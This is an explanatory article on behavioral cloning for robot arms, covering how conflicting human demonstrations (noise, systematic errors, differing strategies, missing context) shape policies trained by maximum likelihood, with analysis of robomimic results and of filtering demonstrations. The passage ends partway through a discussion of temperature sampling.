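# Noisy and Inconsistent Human Demonstrations in Behavioral Cloning, and How to Filter Them

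## How behavioral cloning learns from human demonstrations

Behavioral cloning (BC) trains a machine to do a task by copying people. A person performs the task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. A neural network then learns to predict the actions from the readings. Dean Pomerleau used the method in the late 1980s to steer a vehicle. Today it is a standard way to teach robot arms to handle objects, and most research on faulty demonstrations comes from that field.

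People demonstrating a task hesitate, miss a grasp and try again, or do the same job in different ways. Their recordings therefore often contain conflicting actions, meaning clearly different actions in situations that the network can't tell apart or can barely tell apart. One response is filtering, which removes the worst recordings before training. A filter may be good at finding bad recordings and still not make the robot more successful. The way behavioral cloning uses the recordings explains how this can happen.

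### States, actions and policies

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had people steer simulated robot arms with smartphones. The operators watched a video stream of the simulation in a web browser, and some were thousands of miles from the server. In one task, Square, the arm must pick up a square nut and put it on a peg. The nut starts each attempt at a different position and angle, and the fit is tight enough that small alignment errors matter.

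The state is the information the network receives at one moment. In the simplest version of Square, it consists of the positions and orientations of the gripper and the nut, plus the positions of the gripper's fingers. Another version replaces the nut's position and orientation with images from two cameras. Many authors call this input the observation and use "state" for the full condition of the world, which sensors capture only in part.

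An action is the command the operator gives in a particular state. In the Square task, it is a list of seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing the fingers. The arm receives a new action 20 times a second.

A demonstration is one recorded attempt, stored as a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. An experienced operator needed 151 steps on average to put the nut on the peg, or about seven and a half seconds. Six operators of differing skill took longer on average across the 300 successful demonstrations they recorded. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a total of 80,731 steps for that dataset, or about 269 per demonstration.

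A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. A rollout is one run of the trained policy in the environment, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task. For the Square task, Mandlekar and colleagues ran 50 rollouts at each evaluation and capped each at 400 or 500 steps, depending on the dataset. Plain BC reached a success rate of 78.7% with 200 demonstrations from the experienced operator. This figure somewhat overstates the policy's performance because it averages the best evaluation from each of three training runs.

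### The loss

BC breaks the demonstrations up into pairs of a state and the action taken in it. Training then adjusts the network to lower the loss, which is the average of −log π(a|s) over all N recorded pairs:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

If the policy gives a recorded action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.1 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. (The actions in Square are continuous, so π(a|s) is a probability density and the loss can fall below zero, but a higher density still means a lower loss.) The policy with the lowest loss gives the recorded actions the highest joint probability, which is why statisticians call the procedure maximum likelihood. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that this is also maximum likelihood for whole demonstrations. The probability of a whole demonstration includes the chance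 of its starting position and of every physical transition, but those factors do not depend on the policy, so they do not affect which policy maximizes that probability.

What would this procedure find with unlimited data? Let p(a|s) stand for the demonstrators' action distribution, meaning how often the demonstrators, taken together, choose action a in state s. With enough data the loss becomes an average over the states they visit and the actions they take there. Adding and subtracting log p(a|s) inside that average splits it into two terms:

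L(π) = average over visited states of [ KL( p(·|s) ‖ π(·|s) ) + H( p(·|s) ) ]

The term H is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Because H does not depend on the policy, training can lower the loss only by lowering the other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrators' action distribution to the policy's. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) gives the BC objective in this form.

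KL divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. Here, it is the average logarithm of the ratio between the demonstrators' probability for an action and the policy's, with each action weighted by how often the demonstrators choose it. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. It grows very large when the demonstrators regularly take an action that the policy gives almost no probability. Giving probability to actions nobody takes increases the divergence less, because its only effect is to leave less probability for the actions people do take.

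Suppose that in some state the operators close the gripper 90% of the time and wait 10% of the time, while the policy assigns these actions probabilities of 60% and 40%. The KL divergence is then about 0.226 and the entropy about 0.325, which add up to a loss of 0.551. A policy that matched the operators perfectly would still have a loss of 0.325. The loss therefore depends on how consistent the operators are as well as how good the policy is.

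The policy learns to imitate what the demonstrators actually did. The distribution p pools the behavior of everyone who contributed, novices and experts alike, and Foster and colleagues stress that their setting does not require the demonstrator to be optimal. If the operators took conflicting actions, a policy that matches p will reproduce the conflict. The training loss weights each state by how often the operators visited it, so a state that nobody visited has no influence. Because real datasets are finite, a large network can also lower its loss by memorizing individual recordings.

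### What the network outputs

A network can represent its choice of action in several ways, which differ in how much of p they can capture.

- A single action. The network outputs one action for each state, and training minimizes the squared distance to the recorded one. This is still maximum likelihood: as *Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning* (2023) notes, the log loss turns into squared error if the policy is a Gaussian, or bell curve, of fixed width.
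- A Gaussian. The network outputs a mean and a spread, so the policy can be more certain in some states than in others.
- A mixture of Gaussians. The network outputs several bell curves and a weight for each, which lets the policy favor several separate actions at once. Mandlekar and colleagues used five curves for their human data.
- A diffusion model. The policy of Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until a usable sequence of actions remains. Training adds noise to recorded actions and has the network predict that noise, which lowers a bound on the KL divergence.
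- A chunk of actions. The policy of Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, predicts the next k actions from a single state, and the robot can carry them out in sequence before the policy predicts again. Chunks combine with any of the other outputs.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write that almost every large robot-training effort they know of since Zhao and colleagues uses action chunks. They add that most current policies are diffusion models, the closely related flow models, or autoregressive models, which build up an action piece by piece as a language model builds up a sentence.

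The richer outputs help less than one might expect. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow models with single-action policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. The two did about equally well on most tasks, but the flow models did better on a few that require high precision, such as tight insertions.

### The loss contains no measure of success

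The BC loss depends only on the recorded states and actions, not on whether the nut ends up on the peg. Mandlekar and colleagues also recorded a reward that marks whether the task is complete, but only the reinforcement learning methods in their study used it. If an operator closes the gripper too early, catches nothing, opens it and tries again, BC training raises the probability of closing early in that state, just as it raises the probability of the successful grasp that follows.

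Discarding failed attempts would not solve this, because all 300 demonstrations in the six-operator Square dataset end with the nut on the peg, even if the operator made mistakes along the way.

A dataset from robomimic, the benchmark that includes Square, shows the effect in an extreme form. The task is to move a soda can from one bin to another. For each of 100 starting positions, an experienced operator recorded one demonstration that placed the can correctly and one that picked it up and threw it out of the workspace. Mandlekar and colleagues trained a BC policy with a memory of earlier steps on all 200 recordings, and it succeeded in 70% of rollouts. The same kind of policy came close to 100% when trained on 100 good demonstrations of the task. Any human viewer could see that the throws were failures, but the loss includes them as examples to match, just like the correct placements.

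### Low prediction error is not success

Engineers usually test a trained network on demonstrations held out of training. The error on these demonstrations measures how well the policy predicts what a person did next, which can differ widely from how well it performs the task.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured the gap between held-out error and real-robot success on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and ran 930 rollouts on the real robot. A diffusion policy had the lowest held-out error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of its rollouts, the arm never left its resting position. The recordings began with a short idle period before the operator moved, and a policy that never starts predicts that period perfectly. Held-out demonstrations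 cannot expose this fault, because the operator starts moving in every one. When Cowling cut the idle periods from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, while held-out scores got slightly worse.

Cowling averaged the errors of different policies over chunks of different lengths, so some of his comparisons are uneven. Two of the policies shared a chunk length. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, yet one succeeded in 38% of rollouts and the other in 73%. The study covers one task on one arm. The tests were run in dimmer light than in the recordings, which accounts for some of the failures to start.

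In other experiments, too, lower error did not reliably mean a higher success rate. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports that, in a simulated chess task, a policy trained on 100 demonstrations had its lowest held-out loss early in training, when its success rate was zero. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had risen to 10%. Across five dataset sizes, policies with nearly the same error, 22 to 24 millimeters, had success rates from 8% to 48%. Mandlekar and colleagues found that the version of a policy with the lowest held-out loss had a success rate 10% to 100% lower, in relative terms, than that of the best version.

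Part of the explanation is that the error is an average over all steps. It gives the same weight to a deviation of a few millimeters while the arm crosses open space, where it is harmless, as to one when the nut is just above the peg, where it makes the task fail. The error also penalizes a policy for approaching the nut from the left when the operator approached from the right, even if either approach would work. Pan and colleagues make the general point that control requires only some action that leads to success, whereas the loss rewards matching the whole distribution of demonstrated actions.

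Removing the demonstrations that are hardest to predict usually lowers the loss, because the remaining actions have less entropy. The success rate may rise, fall or stay the same, so judging a filter requires rollouts.

Distribution shift is the difference between the states in the demonstrations and the states the trained policy reaches. The loss and the held-out error don't cover states that only the policy reaches, where one error can lead to another.

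## What makes a demonstration bad: noise, mistakes, differing strategies and missing context

People record conflicting actions for four main reasons: their hands shake, they repeat the same mistake, they choose different ways of doing the task, or they act on information the policy doesn't receive. The recordings show that the actions conflict but not why. The reason matters because deleting the data helps with some of these problems and makes others worse.

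### Four sources of conflicting actions

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, treat the recorded action a as the intended action a* plus an error ε:

a = a* + ε, where ε follows an unknown distribution P(ε | s)

The distribution of the error can vary from state to state. If the errors in a given state average to zero, they are noise. Otherwise, the person is making a systematic error there.

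Trembling hands and jittery control devices add zero-mean noise, which pushes the gripper slightly left on one attempt and slightly right on the next. The average of many recordings comes close to the action the person intended, though no single recording shows it exactly. Deleting the noisiest recordings improves precision somewhat but also removes examples that were correct on average.

Systematic errors do not cancel out as more demonstrations are collected. An operator who opens the gripper just before the nut is over the peg will probably do so again, so more recordings from that operator only make the wrong action more common. Sagheb and Losey list several causes of human error, including pressing the wrong joystick button and delays in the controls. A delay makes every reaction late. At 20 actions a second, an operator who reacts to an image that is a fifth of a second old makes each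 correction four steps late.

If an operator presses the wrong button once in a hundred demonstrations, the correct action is still the most common one. Some methods therefore train the policy to follow the most common action, but Sagheb and Losey point out that this fails when most of the data are poor. If every operator makes the same mistake, the actions don't conflict, so looking for disagreement between demonstrations won't reveal the error.

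People who use different strategies intend different actions, so there may be no error to remove. In Push-T, a benchmark in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the robot can go around the block on the left or the right. Chi and colleagues call this short-horizon multimodality, meaning several ways to reach the same immediate goal. In long-horizon multimodality, people complete the parts of a task in different orders. For example, the Franka Kitchen benchmark has 566 human demonstrations, each completing four tasks in an arbitrary order.

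Differing strategies do not always harm the policy. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained standard diffusion policies on data split almost evenly between two strategies. On three tasks (Push-T, block stacking and bread placing), the policies used one strategy about 96% to 98% of the time. They still succeeded in 97% of stacking attempts and all bread-placing attempts. A modified policy that used both strategies more evenly did about as well. Pan and colleagues likewise found that a trained flow policy went around the block on only one side, even where both sides were equally good. Chi and colleagues, however, had reported that their diffusion policy went left and right about equally often. Whether a policy keeps both strategies evidently depends on details of the data and the training.

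Missing context is the hardest source to recognize because the person may have acted perfectly. Mandlekar and colleagues note that a person's actions may depend on their past actions, the history of the attempt and the control device, as well as the current observation. An operator who has twice failed to grip the nut by its handle may try another part of it, even though the nut and the gripper are in the same positions as before.

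Sagheb and Losey faced this problem when they taught a robot arm to play air hockey. They solved it by including the puck's previous position in the state along with its current one. Without the previous position, a puck moving toward the robot would look the same as one moving away, and the demonstrators' reactions to the two would seem to conflict. Deleting demonstrations to resolve the conflict would have removed correct reactions to pucks moving in one direction or the other.

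In robomimic, the operators watched the same front or shoulder cameras that supply images to the image-based policies. Those policies therefore probably lack the operator's memory and intentions more than any view of the scene.

### Slow but consistent demonstrations

A slow demonstration can still agree with faster ones about which way to move. Suppose an operator follows the same path as an expert at half the speed, so that in each state the operator's command points in the same direction as the expert's but is half as large. A policy trained only on this operator's demonstrations would do the task correctly but take twice as long. If the training data includes both operators, their commands differ in speed, but a command of intermediate size still moves the gripper in the right direction.

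Slow operators have more influence on training because BC treats every step as a training example. On Square, the two least skilled robomimic operators averaged 357 steps per demonstration and the two most skilled averaged 185. If each pair contributes 100 demonstrations, about 66% of the training examples come from the less skilled pair.

Time limits can also make a slow policy look incompetent. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) took 40 successful Square demonstrations from the six-operator data, half from the best group and half from the worst. They ranged from 123 to 1,051 steps. Mandlekar and colleagues stopped rollouts after 500 steps when they tested policies trained on this data, so a policy that copied the longest demonstration perfectly would have counted as a failure.

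Belkhale and colleagues call length a crude measure of quality. Shorter demonstrations give the policy fewer chances to depart from the demonstrator, but this helps only if the faster actions are no harder to copy. Removing demonstrations that are merely slow makes the policy faster but also discards correct examples. Long recordings often contain fumbles, so a filter based on length will remove some flawed demonstrations and some that are only slow.

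### Hard cases

Real recordings often combine these sources, and a decision to keep or delete a whole demonstration can be too coarse.

An operator who pauses above the peg to check the alignment may record dozens of steps in which the arm stays still, followed by one in which it moves. These actions conflict because the state is the same throughout and the recording lacks the context that explains the change, which is the operator's decision to move. Pan and colleagues observed such pauses of varying length in Tool Hang, a robomimic task in which the robot assembles a small stand and hangs a wrench on it.

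Like the idle periods in Cowling's recordings, such pauses can teach a policy to stay still, especially if it chooses one action at a time. Chi and colleagues report that policies with a short memory of earlier steps often got stuck in real-world tests unless engineers had removed the pauses. In their real-world version of Push-T, they kept the pauses because the task required them. A policy with memory then got stuck near the block in 8 of 20 rollouts, which they attribute partly to the pauses. Deleting only the still steps removes the conflict and keeps the good insertion, which would be lost if the whole demonstration were deleted. This does little harm unless the task requires waiting, as pouring a liquid can.

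If a demonstration contains a fumbled grasp followed by a good recovery, removing all of it stops the policy from learning to close the gripper too early, but also removes the steps in which the operator opens the gripper, lines it up again and succeeds. The policy will need those steps if it misses too. Removing only the steps that lead to the miss would keep most of the benefit without losing the recovery.

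*Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) supports this more selective approach with a drawer task on a real robot arm. A diffusion policy trained on all the demonstrations from ordinary users completed the full task in 15% of 20 rollouts. After the GiB method masked the parts it flagged as bad, the policy succeeded in 70% of 40 rollouts. Three other masking methods reached between 27.5% and 45%, so the success rate depends heavily on masking the right steps.

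Filtering by agreement can remove the better demonstrations when they are rare. Suppose 95 demonstrations carry the nut around an obstacle and five carry it over the top, which is shorter and safer. A scorer based on agreement will rank those five lowest. Removing them makes the data more consistent but loses the only examples of the better route. Keeping them may not help much either, because a policy that matches the data will take that route only 5% of the time. An engineer who wants the robot to use the better route needs to collect more examples of it or remove many of the others.

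The last case is a failed attempt whose first half is perfect. In robomimic's soda can demonstrations, the operator approached and grasped the can in much the same way before either placing it or throwing it away. The policy's input doesn't include which ending the operator intended. Removing the throws should eliminate nearly all the harm to the policy, since training on the good demonstrations alone was enough for near-perfect success.

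Discarding the failed recordings also removes 100 correct approaches and grasps. Losing them hardly affects the policy if 100 good demonstrations remain. If only ten remain, those approaches and grasps could be valuable, and it would be better to keep only the part of each failed recording before the operator starts to throw. This requires a person or a method to find where the throw starts.

### Dataset quality depends on the learner

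Belkhale and colleagues objected that researchers used "quality" loosely, to mean either the demonstrator's skill or the range of states in the data. They defined it through the policy that training produces:

Q(D; π_E, A) = −D_f(ρ_A, ρ_E)

Here D is the dataset, π_E is the policy the demonstrators follow, and A is the learning algorithm. ρ_A is the distribution of states that the trained policy visits, and ρ_E is the distribution that the demonstrators visit. D_f is an f-divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, such as KL divergence. Dataset quality is therefore the negative of the trained policy's distribution shift. Its maximum is zero, which a dataset reaches if the trained policy visits each state as often as the demonstrators do.

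Under this definition, the quality of a dataset depends on the learner. The air hockey recordings would be poor data for a policy that receives only the puck's current position and better data for one that also receives its previous position. Mixing two strategies can harm a learner that averages them but be harmless to one that chooses one. A filter can therefore help one learner by removing recordings that another could use.

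*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compared several ways of selecting demonstrations from robomimic's mixed-quality datasets and trained diffusion policies on each selection. The selections with the highest human quality labels did not always produce the most successful policies.

A weakness of this definition is that it compares the trained policy with what the demonstrators did, including their mistakes. If a person always drops the nut beside the peg in the same way, a policy can copy this closely and never succeed, yet the dataset will have nearly perfect quality by this definition. Sagheb and Losey distinguish the policy a person intends to teach from the one the person follows. Measuring distribution shift against the intended policy would count the dropped nut as a fault, but nobody has recordings of that policy. The original definition works best when the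 demonstrators reliably succeed. Even then, engineers have to train and run a policy to measure the quality of its data.

### Six operators and one expert

The robomimic study supplies the main evidence on how operator skill affects BC, and many later studies reuse its datasets. For most tasks, Mandlekar and colleagues collected 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator and 300 from a group of six, who recorded 50 each. The researchers classed two of the six as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse", according to each operator's experience.

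They compared plain BC with BC-RNN, which uses a recurrent neural network. This kind of network carries a hidden state, a set of numbers that summarizes its recent inputs, from one step to the next. The table gives their success rates on Square, in percent. Policies in the "state" columns received the nut's exact position, and those in the "image" columns received camera images instead.

| Demonstrations | Average steps | BC, state | BC-RNN, state | BC, image | BC-RNN, image |
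|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One expert, 200 | 151 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six operators, 300 | 269 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| Better, 100 | 185 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 49.3 | 60.0 |
| Okay, 100 | 265 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 28.7 | 44.0 |
| Worse, 100 | 357 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 17.3 | 36.7 |
| Worse and better, 200 | 271 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 38.7 | 57.3 |
| Okay and better, 200 | 225 | 56.7 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 62.0 |

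Plain BC did much better with 200 demonstrations from the expert than with 300 from the six operators. With exact positions, it succeeded 58.7% of the time when trained on the better group of operators alone and 46.7% when the researchers added the worse group. The same addition improved BC-RNN from 66.0% to 73.3%, so filtering out the worse group's data would have helped plain BC but hurt BC-RNN.

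The effect of skill also depends on the task. Trained on any group's data, both methods lifted a cube at least 96% of the time. For moving a can between bins, the gap in success rate between the worse and better groups was about 27 percentage points for plain BC and only 7 for BC-RNN.

These comparisons cannot show which source of conflict caused the harm, because the groups differed in several ways at once. Mandlekar and colleagues mention noisy movements, missed grasps and large differences in length. Belkhale and colleagues watched the worse group's Square demonstrations and saw a difference in strategy, with operators gripping various parts of the nut instead of its handle.

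Other researchers have found the same ordering but different success rates. Belkhale and colleagues trained their own BC policies, which succeeded in 36% of rollouts with the better group's data, 12% with the okay group's and 2% with the worse group's. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) repeated part of the BC-RNN experiment and got 61.3% for the better group and 42.0% for the worse. The margins of error from its three training runs are wide, and those for the two groups just overlap.

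In Robomimic's published results, one expert demonstration matched roughly two and a half from the worse group of inexperienced operators, at a success rate of about 39%. BC-RNN reached 38.7% with 36 training demonstrations from the expert and 39.3% with 90 from the worse group. (The worse group recorded 100, but the researchers held out 10% of each dataset.) The policies trained on the worse group's data also had five more seconds to finish, so the true ratio may be somewhat higher.

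All of robomimic's simulated success rates, including the 78.7% for plain BC, come from the best checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, in each training run. For policies given exact positions, Mandlekar and colleagues tested 40 checkpoints in 50 rollouts each and chose the best. This favors checkpoints that got lucky in testing. If all 40 had a true success rate of 50%, the best would be expected to score about 65% by chance.

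Chi and colleagues' later reproduction of BC-RNN on the six-operator Square data shows the size of the inflation. Its best checkpoints averaged 86%, while its last ten averaged 59%. Because the inflation affects every dataset, comparisons between datasets are more trustworthy than absolute figures, but differences of a few points mean little. BC-RNN's gain of 7.3 points from the worse group's data is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

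### Why history helps

Adding the worse group's data shows the policy more starting positions and situations, which should help any learner, but it also adds conflicting actions. A learner gains if it can use the extra coverage and the conflicts do it little harm.

Plain BC uses only the current state. Its output here was a mixture of bell curves, and during a rollout the policy picked one at random at every step. If one curve represents a grip on the handle and another a grip on the far edge, the policy can switch between them 20 times a second and complete neither. BC-RNN also picks a curve at every step, but the curves' weights depend on recent steps too, so once the gripper has started toward the handle, the network can give the far-edge curve almost no weight.

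Information theory describes the advantage. Let h be the recent history. On average, knowing h cannot make the demonstrators' next action less predictable:

H(a | s, h) ≤ H(a | s)

Suppose half of the demonstrations in some state go left and half go right. The entropy of the choice is 0.69 nats. If the last few movements predict the direction with 95% accuracy, taking them into account lowers the entropy to about 0.20 nats, so most of the apparent conflict came from leaving out the history.

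History cannot resolve every conflict. BC-RNN trained on sequences of ten steps, or half a second, and cleared its memory every ten steps during rollouts. That is long enough to reveal which way an operator is moving and how fast, but not whether a pause has lasted one second or three. Random tremor is unpredictable even with a perfect memory. A systematic error may become easier to copy with history, because the network can learn which movements usually come before it.

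The results partly support this explanation. With exact positions on Square, BC-RNN beat plain BC by about 5 points on the single expert's data and by about 25 on the six operators' data, which contained more conflict. A hierarchical version of BC, which picks a short-term goal and pursues it for several steps, also gained slightly from the worse group's data, rising from 61.3% to 65.3%.

Other results fit less well. With camera images, adding the worse group's data lowered BC-RNN's success rate from 60.0% to 57.3%. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the gripper's velocity to the state, BC-RNN's success rate on the six-operator Square data fell from 78.0% to 16.0%, although velocity should also help distinguish operators and strategies. They suspect that the network overfitted to the extra inputs. Context that could in principle resolve a conflict can still make a policy worse when the policy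 learns from a few hundred demonstrations.

### Later policies on the same data

Chi and colleagues tested diffusion policies on the robomimic datasets and reported both the best checkpoint and the average of the last ten. The averages are more useful for judging the effect of operator skill. The table gives these averages in percent for policies that received exact positions, first with the single-expert dataset and then with the six-operator dataset. In Transport, two robot arms work together to move a hammer from one container to another. Experienced operators need about three times as many steps for this task as for Square.

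| Policy | Square, expert | Square, six operators | Transport, expert | Transport, six operators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BC-RNN | 73 | 59 | 47 | 20 |
| Diffusion, convolutional network | 93 | 82 | 82 | 46 |
| Diffusion, transformer | 89 | 81 | 84 | 35 |

The diffusion policies did better than BC-RNN on every dataset. With mixed data, they lost somewhat fewer points than BC-RNN on Square but more on Transport. Operator skill therefore still matters with a more capable policy, at least on a long task.

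The comparison is limited by a bug in the evaluation code, which meant that the robomimic tests used only 22 starting positions instead of 50. The diffusion policies also specified where the gripper should go, while BC-RNN specified how it should move, because each method worked best that way. In addition, the diffusion policies planned several actions at a time, in chunks. Pan and colleagues attribute most of the advantage of such policies to their network designs and action chunks, because policies trained with squared error usually did about as well when they had both.

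The convolutional diffusion policy reached 97% success on the six-operator Square data without any filtering, when scored by its best checkpoint. A filter tested that way could raise the score by at most three percentage points, even if the data contain many mistakes.

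## What maximum likelihood learns from conflicting actions

When a state appears many times in the recordings, the policy with the highest likelihood gives each action a probability equal to its frequency in that state. If the operators closed the gripper too early 20% of the time, the trained policy also closes it too early 20% of the time. More recordings make the policy match the operators' error rate more closely but do not lower that rate.

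### Matching the recorded frequencies

Suppose a state occurs n times in the data and action a follows it nₐ times. The state adds this amount to the loss, before the division by N:

−Σₐ nₐ log π(a)

The probabilities must add up to 1, so training can raise one only by lowering another. Raising π(a) by a tiny amount δ lowers the sum by δ·nₐ/π(a). Taking δ away from another action b raises the sum by δ·n_b/π(b). Such trades keep lowering the loss until the ratio nₐ/π(a) is the same for every action, which happens only when

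π(a) = nₐ / n

Suppose the operators acted correctly 80 times and wrongly 20 times. If the policy gives the correct action a probability of 0.9, the ratios of count to probability are 80/0.9 ≈ 89 for the correct action and 20/0.1 = 200 for the mistake, so training moves probability back toward the mistake. At probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, both ratios equal 100, and moving probability between the actions can't reduce the loss.

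The derivation assumes that the network is flexible enough to set the probabilities in this state freely. Sagheb and Losey attribute the copying of mistakes to the BC loss being averaged over the actions people took, which are the only ones engineers have. BC would learn the intended policy if the loss were averaged over the actions people meant to take.

The soda can recordings in robomimic allow a rough check. Half are correct placements and half are throws, so a policy that matches these frequencies should place the can in about 50% of rollouts. Besides the 70% for BC-RNN, Mandlekar and colleagues report 64% for plain BC with exact positions. With camera images, they report 57% for plain BC and 62% for BC-RNN. Picking the best checkpoint can make a true rate of 50% appear to be about 65%, so these results are close to what frequency matching predicts.

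### Why leaving out an action costs more than adding one

The KL divergence that BC minimizes, Σ p log(p/π), can favor the worse of two policies. Suppose the demonstrators act correctly 90% of the time and make one particular mistake 10% of the time. Compare two policies:

- Policy A acts correctly 99.9% of the time and makes the mistake 0.1% of the time.
- Policy B acts correctly 81% of the time, makes the mistake 9% of the time, and spends the remaining 10% on a useless action that nobody demonstrated.

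Policy A plainly controls the robot better, but its divergence is 0.37, compared with 0.11 for Policy B. Policy A assigns almost no probability to 10% of the recorded actions, which raises its divergence more than Policy B's small loss of probability on every recorded action raises Policy B's.

The reverse divergence, Σ π log(π/p), weights actions by how often the policy takes them. It is 0.10 for Policy A and infinite for Policy B, because Policy B takes an action the demonstrators never take. Minimizing it tends to produce a policy that concentrates on one common action. BC can't compute it directly, because that requires the demonstrators' probability for any action the policy might take, and the recordings contain only samples of their actions.

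### Averaging two routes and averaging a tremor

With continuous actions, the result also depends on the form of the network's output. Let −1 mean steering left around an obstacle and +1 steering right, and let any action between −0.5 and 0.5 hit the obstacle. Half the demonstrators go left and half go right. A network that outputs a single action a has the expected squared error

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

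This is smallest at a = 0, so the robot drives into the obstacle. Either correct action would have twice the error.

A single Gaussian learns the mean and variance of the data, which are 0 and 1. Its most probable action is again 0, and a policy that samples from it hits the obstacle 38% of the time. A mixture of two Gaussians can place a narrow curve at −1 and another at +1, each with half the weight, recovering both routes.

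Now suppose there is one correct action, 0.5, and the operators' hands shake with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging works well here because the tremor cancels out over many recordings, leaving a mean of 0.5. But a Gaussian also learns the spread of 0.2, so a policy that samples from it shakes as much as the operators did.

| How the policy acts | Two routes, −1 and +1 | Tremor around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
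| Outputs the mean | Hits the obstacle | Removes the tremor |
| Samples from one Gaussian | Hits the obstacle 38% of the time | Reproduces the tremor |
| Samples from a mixture | Takes either route | Reproduces the tremor |
| Picks one curve of a mixture and uses its center | Takes either route | Removes most of the tremor |

Mandlekar and colleagues used the method in the last row, replacing each curve's learned spread with 0.0001 during rollouts. When they sampled with the learned spread instead, BC-RNN's success rate on the six-operator data fell from 65.3% to 54.7% on Transport with exact positions, and from 76.7% to 68.0% on Square with images. The success rate changed less in the other six comparisons, and in two of them it rose slightly.

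Averaging also fails on real robots. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, trained a surgical robot to grasp tissue from demonstrations of two different approaches. A policy that output a single action averaged the two and never succeeded. Such a policy also failed every time on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes. They point out that the problem can arise even when every demonstrator wants the gripper in the same place. A robot arm can often reach a point with its joints in two different arrangements, and the average of the two sets of joint angles puts the gripper somewhere else.

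### Twenty decisions

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task requires twenty independent choices, demonstrators choose correctly 80% of the time at each one, and any wrong choice is fatal. (To get complete recordings, imagine that an assistant repairs the scene after each mistake so that the person can continue.) A policy that samples at the learned frequencies succeeds with probability

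0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2% of the time. A million demonstrations lead to the same result as ten thousand. With only a few visits to each state, the learned frequencies would be unreliable as well.

Without the assistant, the demonstrators would also succeed only 1.2% of the time, so the policy does no worse than they would. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for single decisions. If several experts contribute equally to the data in every state, a policy that matches the data and samples from it earns the average of their rewards, so it can't beat the best of them.

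The 1.2% figure rests on four premises:

- The policy can represent the conflicting actions.
- It samples its actions.
- It makes each choice independently of the others.
- It can't recover from a wrong choice.

Many real policies violate at least one of these.

### Policies that cannot represent the conflict

If 80% of the demonstrated actions are correct (+1) and 20% are wrong (−1), a policy that outputs the mean outputs 0.6 at every choice instead of reproducing the split. Whether this causes failure depends on how precise the action has to be. The policy always succeeds if the task tolerates anything above 0.5 and always fails if the task requires at least 0.9.

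Mandlekar and colleagues tested how much the form of the output matters by replacing BC-RNN's mixture with a single predicted action. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Demonstrations | State, mixture | State, single action | Images, mixture | Images, single action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Square, experienced operator | 84.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| Transport, experienced operators | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
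| Square, six operators | 78.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 61.3 |
| Transport, six operators | 65.3 | 27.3 | 42.0 | 41.0 |

Removing the mixture made almost no difference with demonstrations from experienced operators. With demonstrations from six operators of differing skill, removing it lowered the success rate in three of four cases, by as much as 58% in relative terms. This pattern is expected if the single-action policy averages conflicting actions.

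The evidence is not conclusive, though. On Transport with images, the mixture made no real difference. The largest drop had a standard deviation of 11 points across training runs. Cutting the network's memory from 400 numbers to 100 also lowered success on the six-operator data just as much as removing the mixture did, to 27.3% on Transport and 58.7% on Square. But the smaller memory also hurt the policy on the experienced operators' Transport data, while removing the mixture did not.

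### Taking the most probable action

The main objection to the twenty-decision argument is that the policy doesn't have to sample its actions. When the demonstrators' mistakes are scattered, the correct action is still the most probable one at each decision. A policy that always takes the most probable action therefore succeeds every time, even though the demonstrators almost never would.

Engineers can move gradually between the two ways of acting by changing the temperature τ. They raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to sum to 1. At τ = 1 the policy samples at the learned frequencies, and as τ approaches zero its chance of choosing the most probable action approaches 100%. In the twenty-decision example, τ = 0.5 raises the chance of a correct choice from 80% to 94% and the success rate from 1.2% to 30%. At τ = 0.25 the success rate is 93%.

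The correct action can be the most common one without a majority of demonstrators choosing it. If 30% choose it and the other 70% are split evenly among ten different mistakes, each mistake accounts for only 7%.

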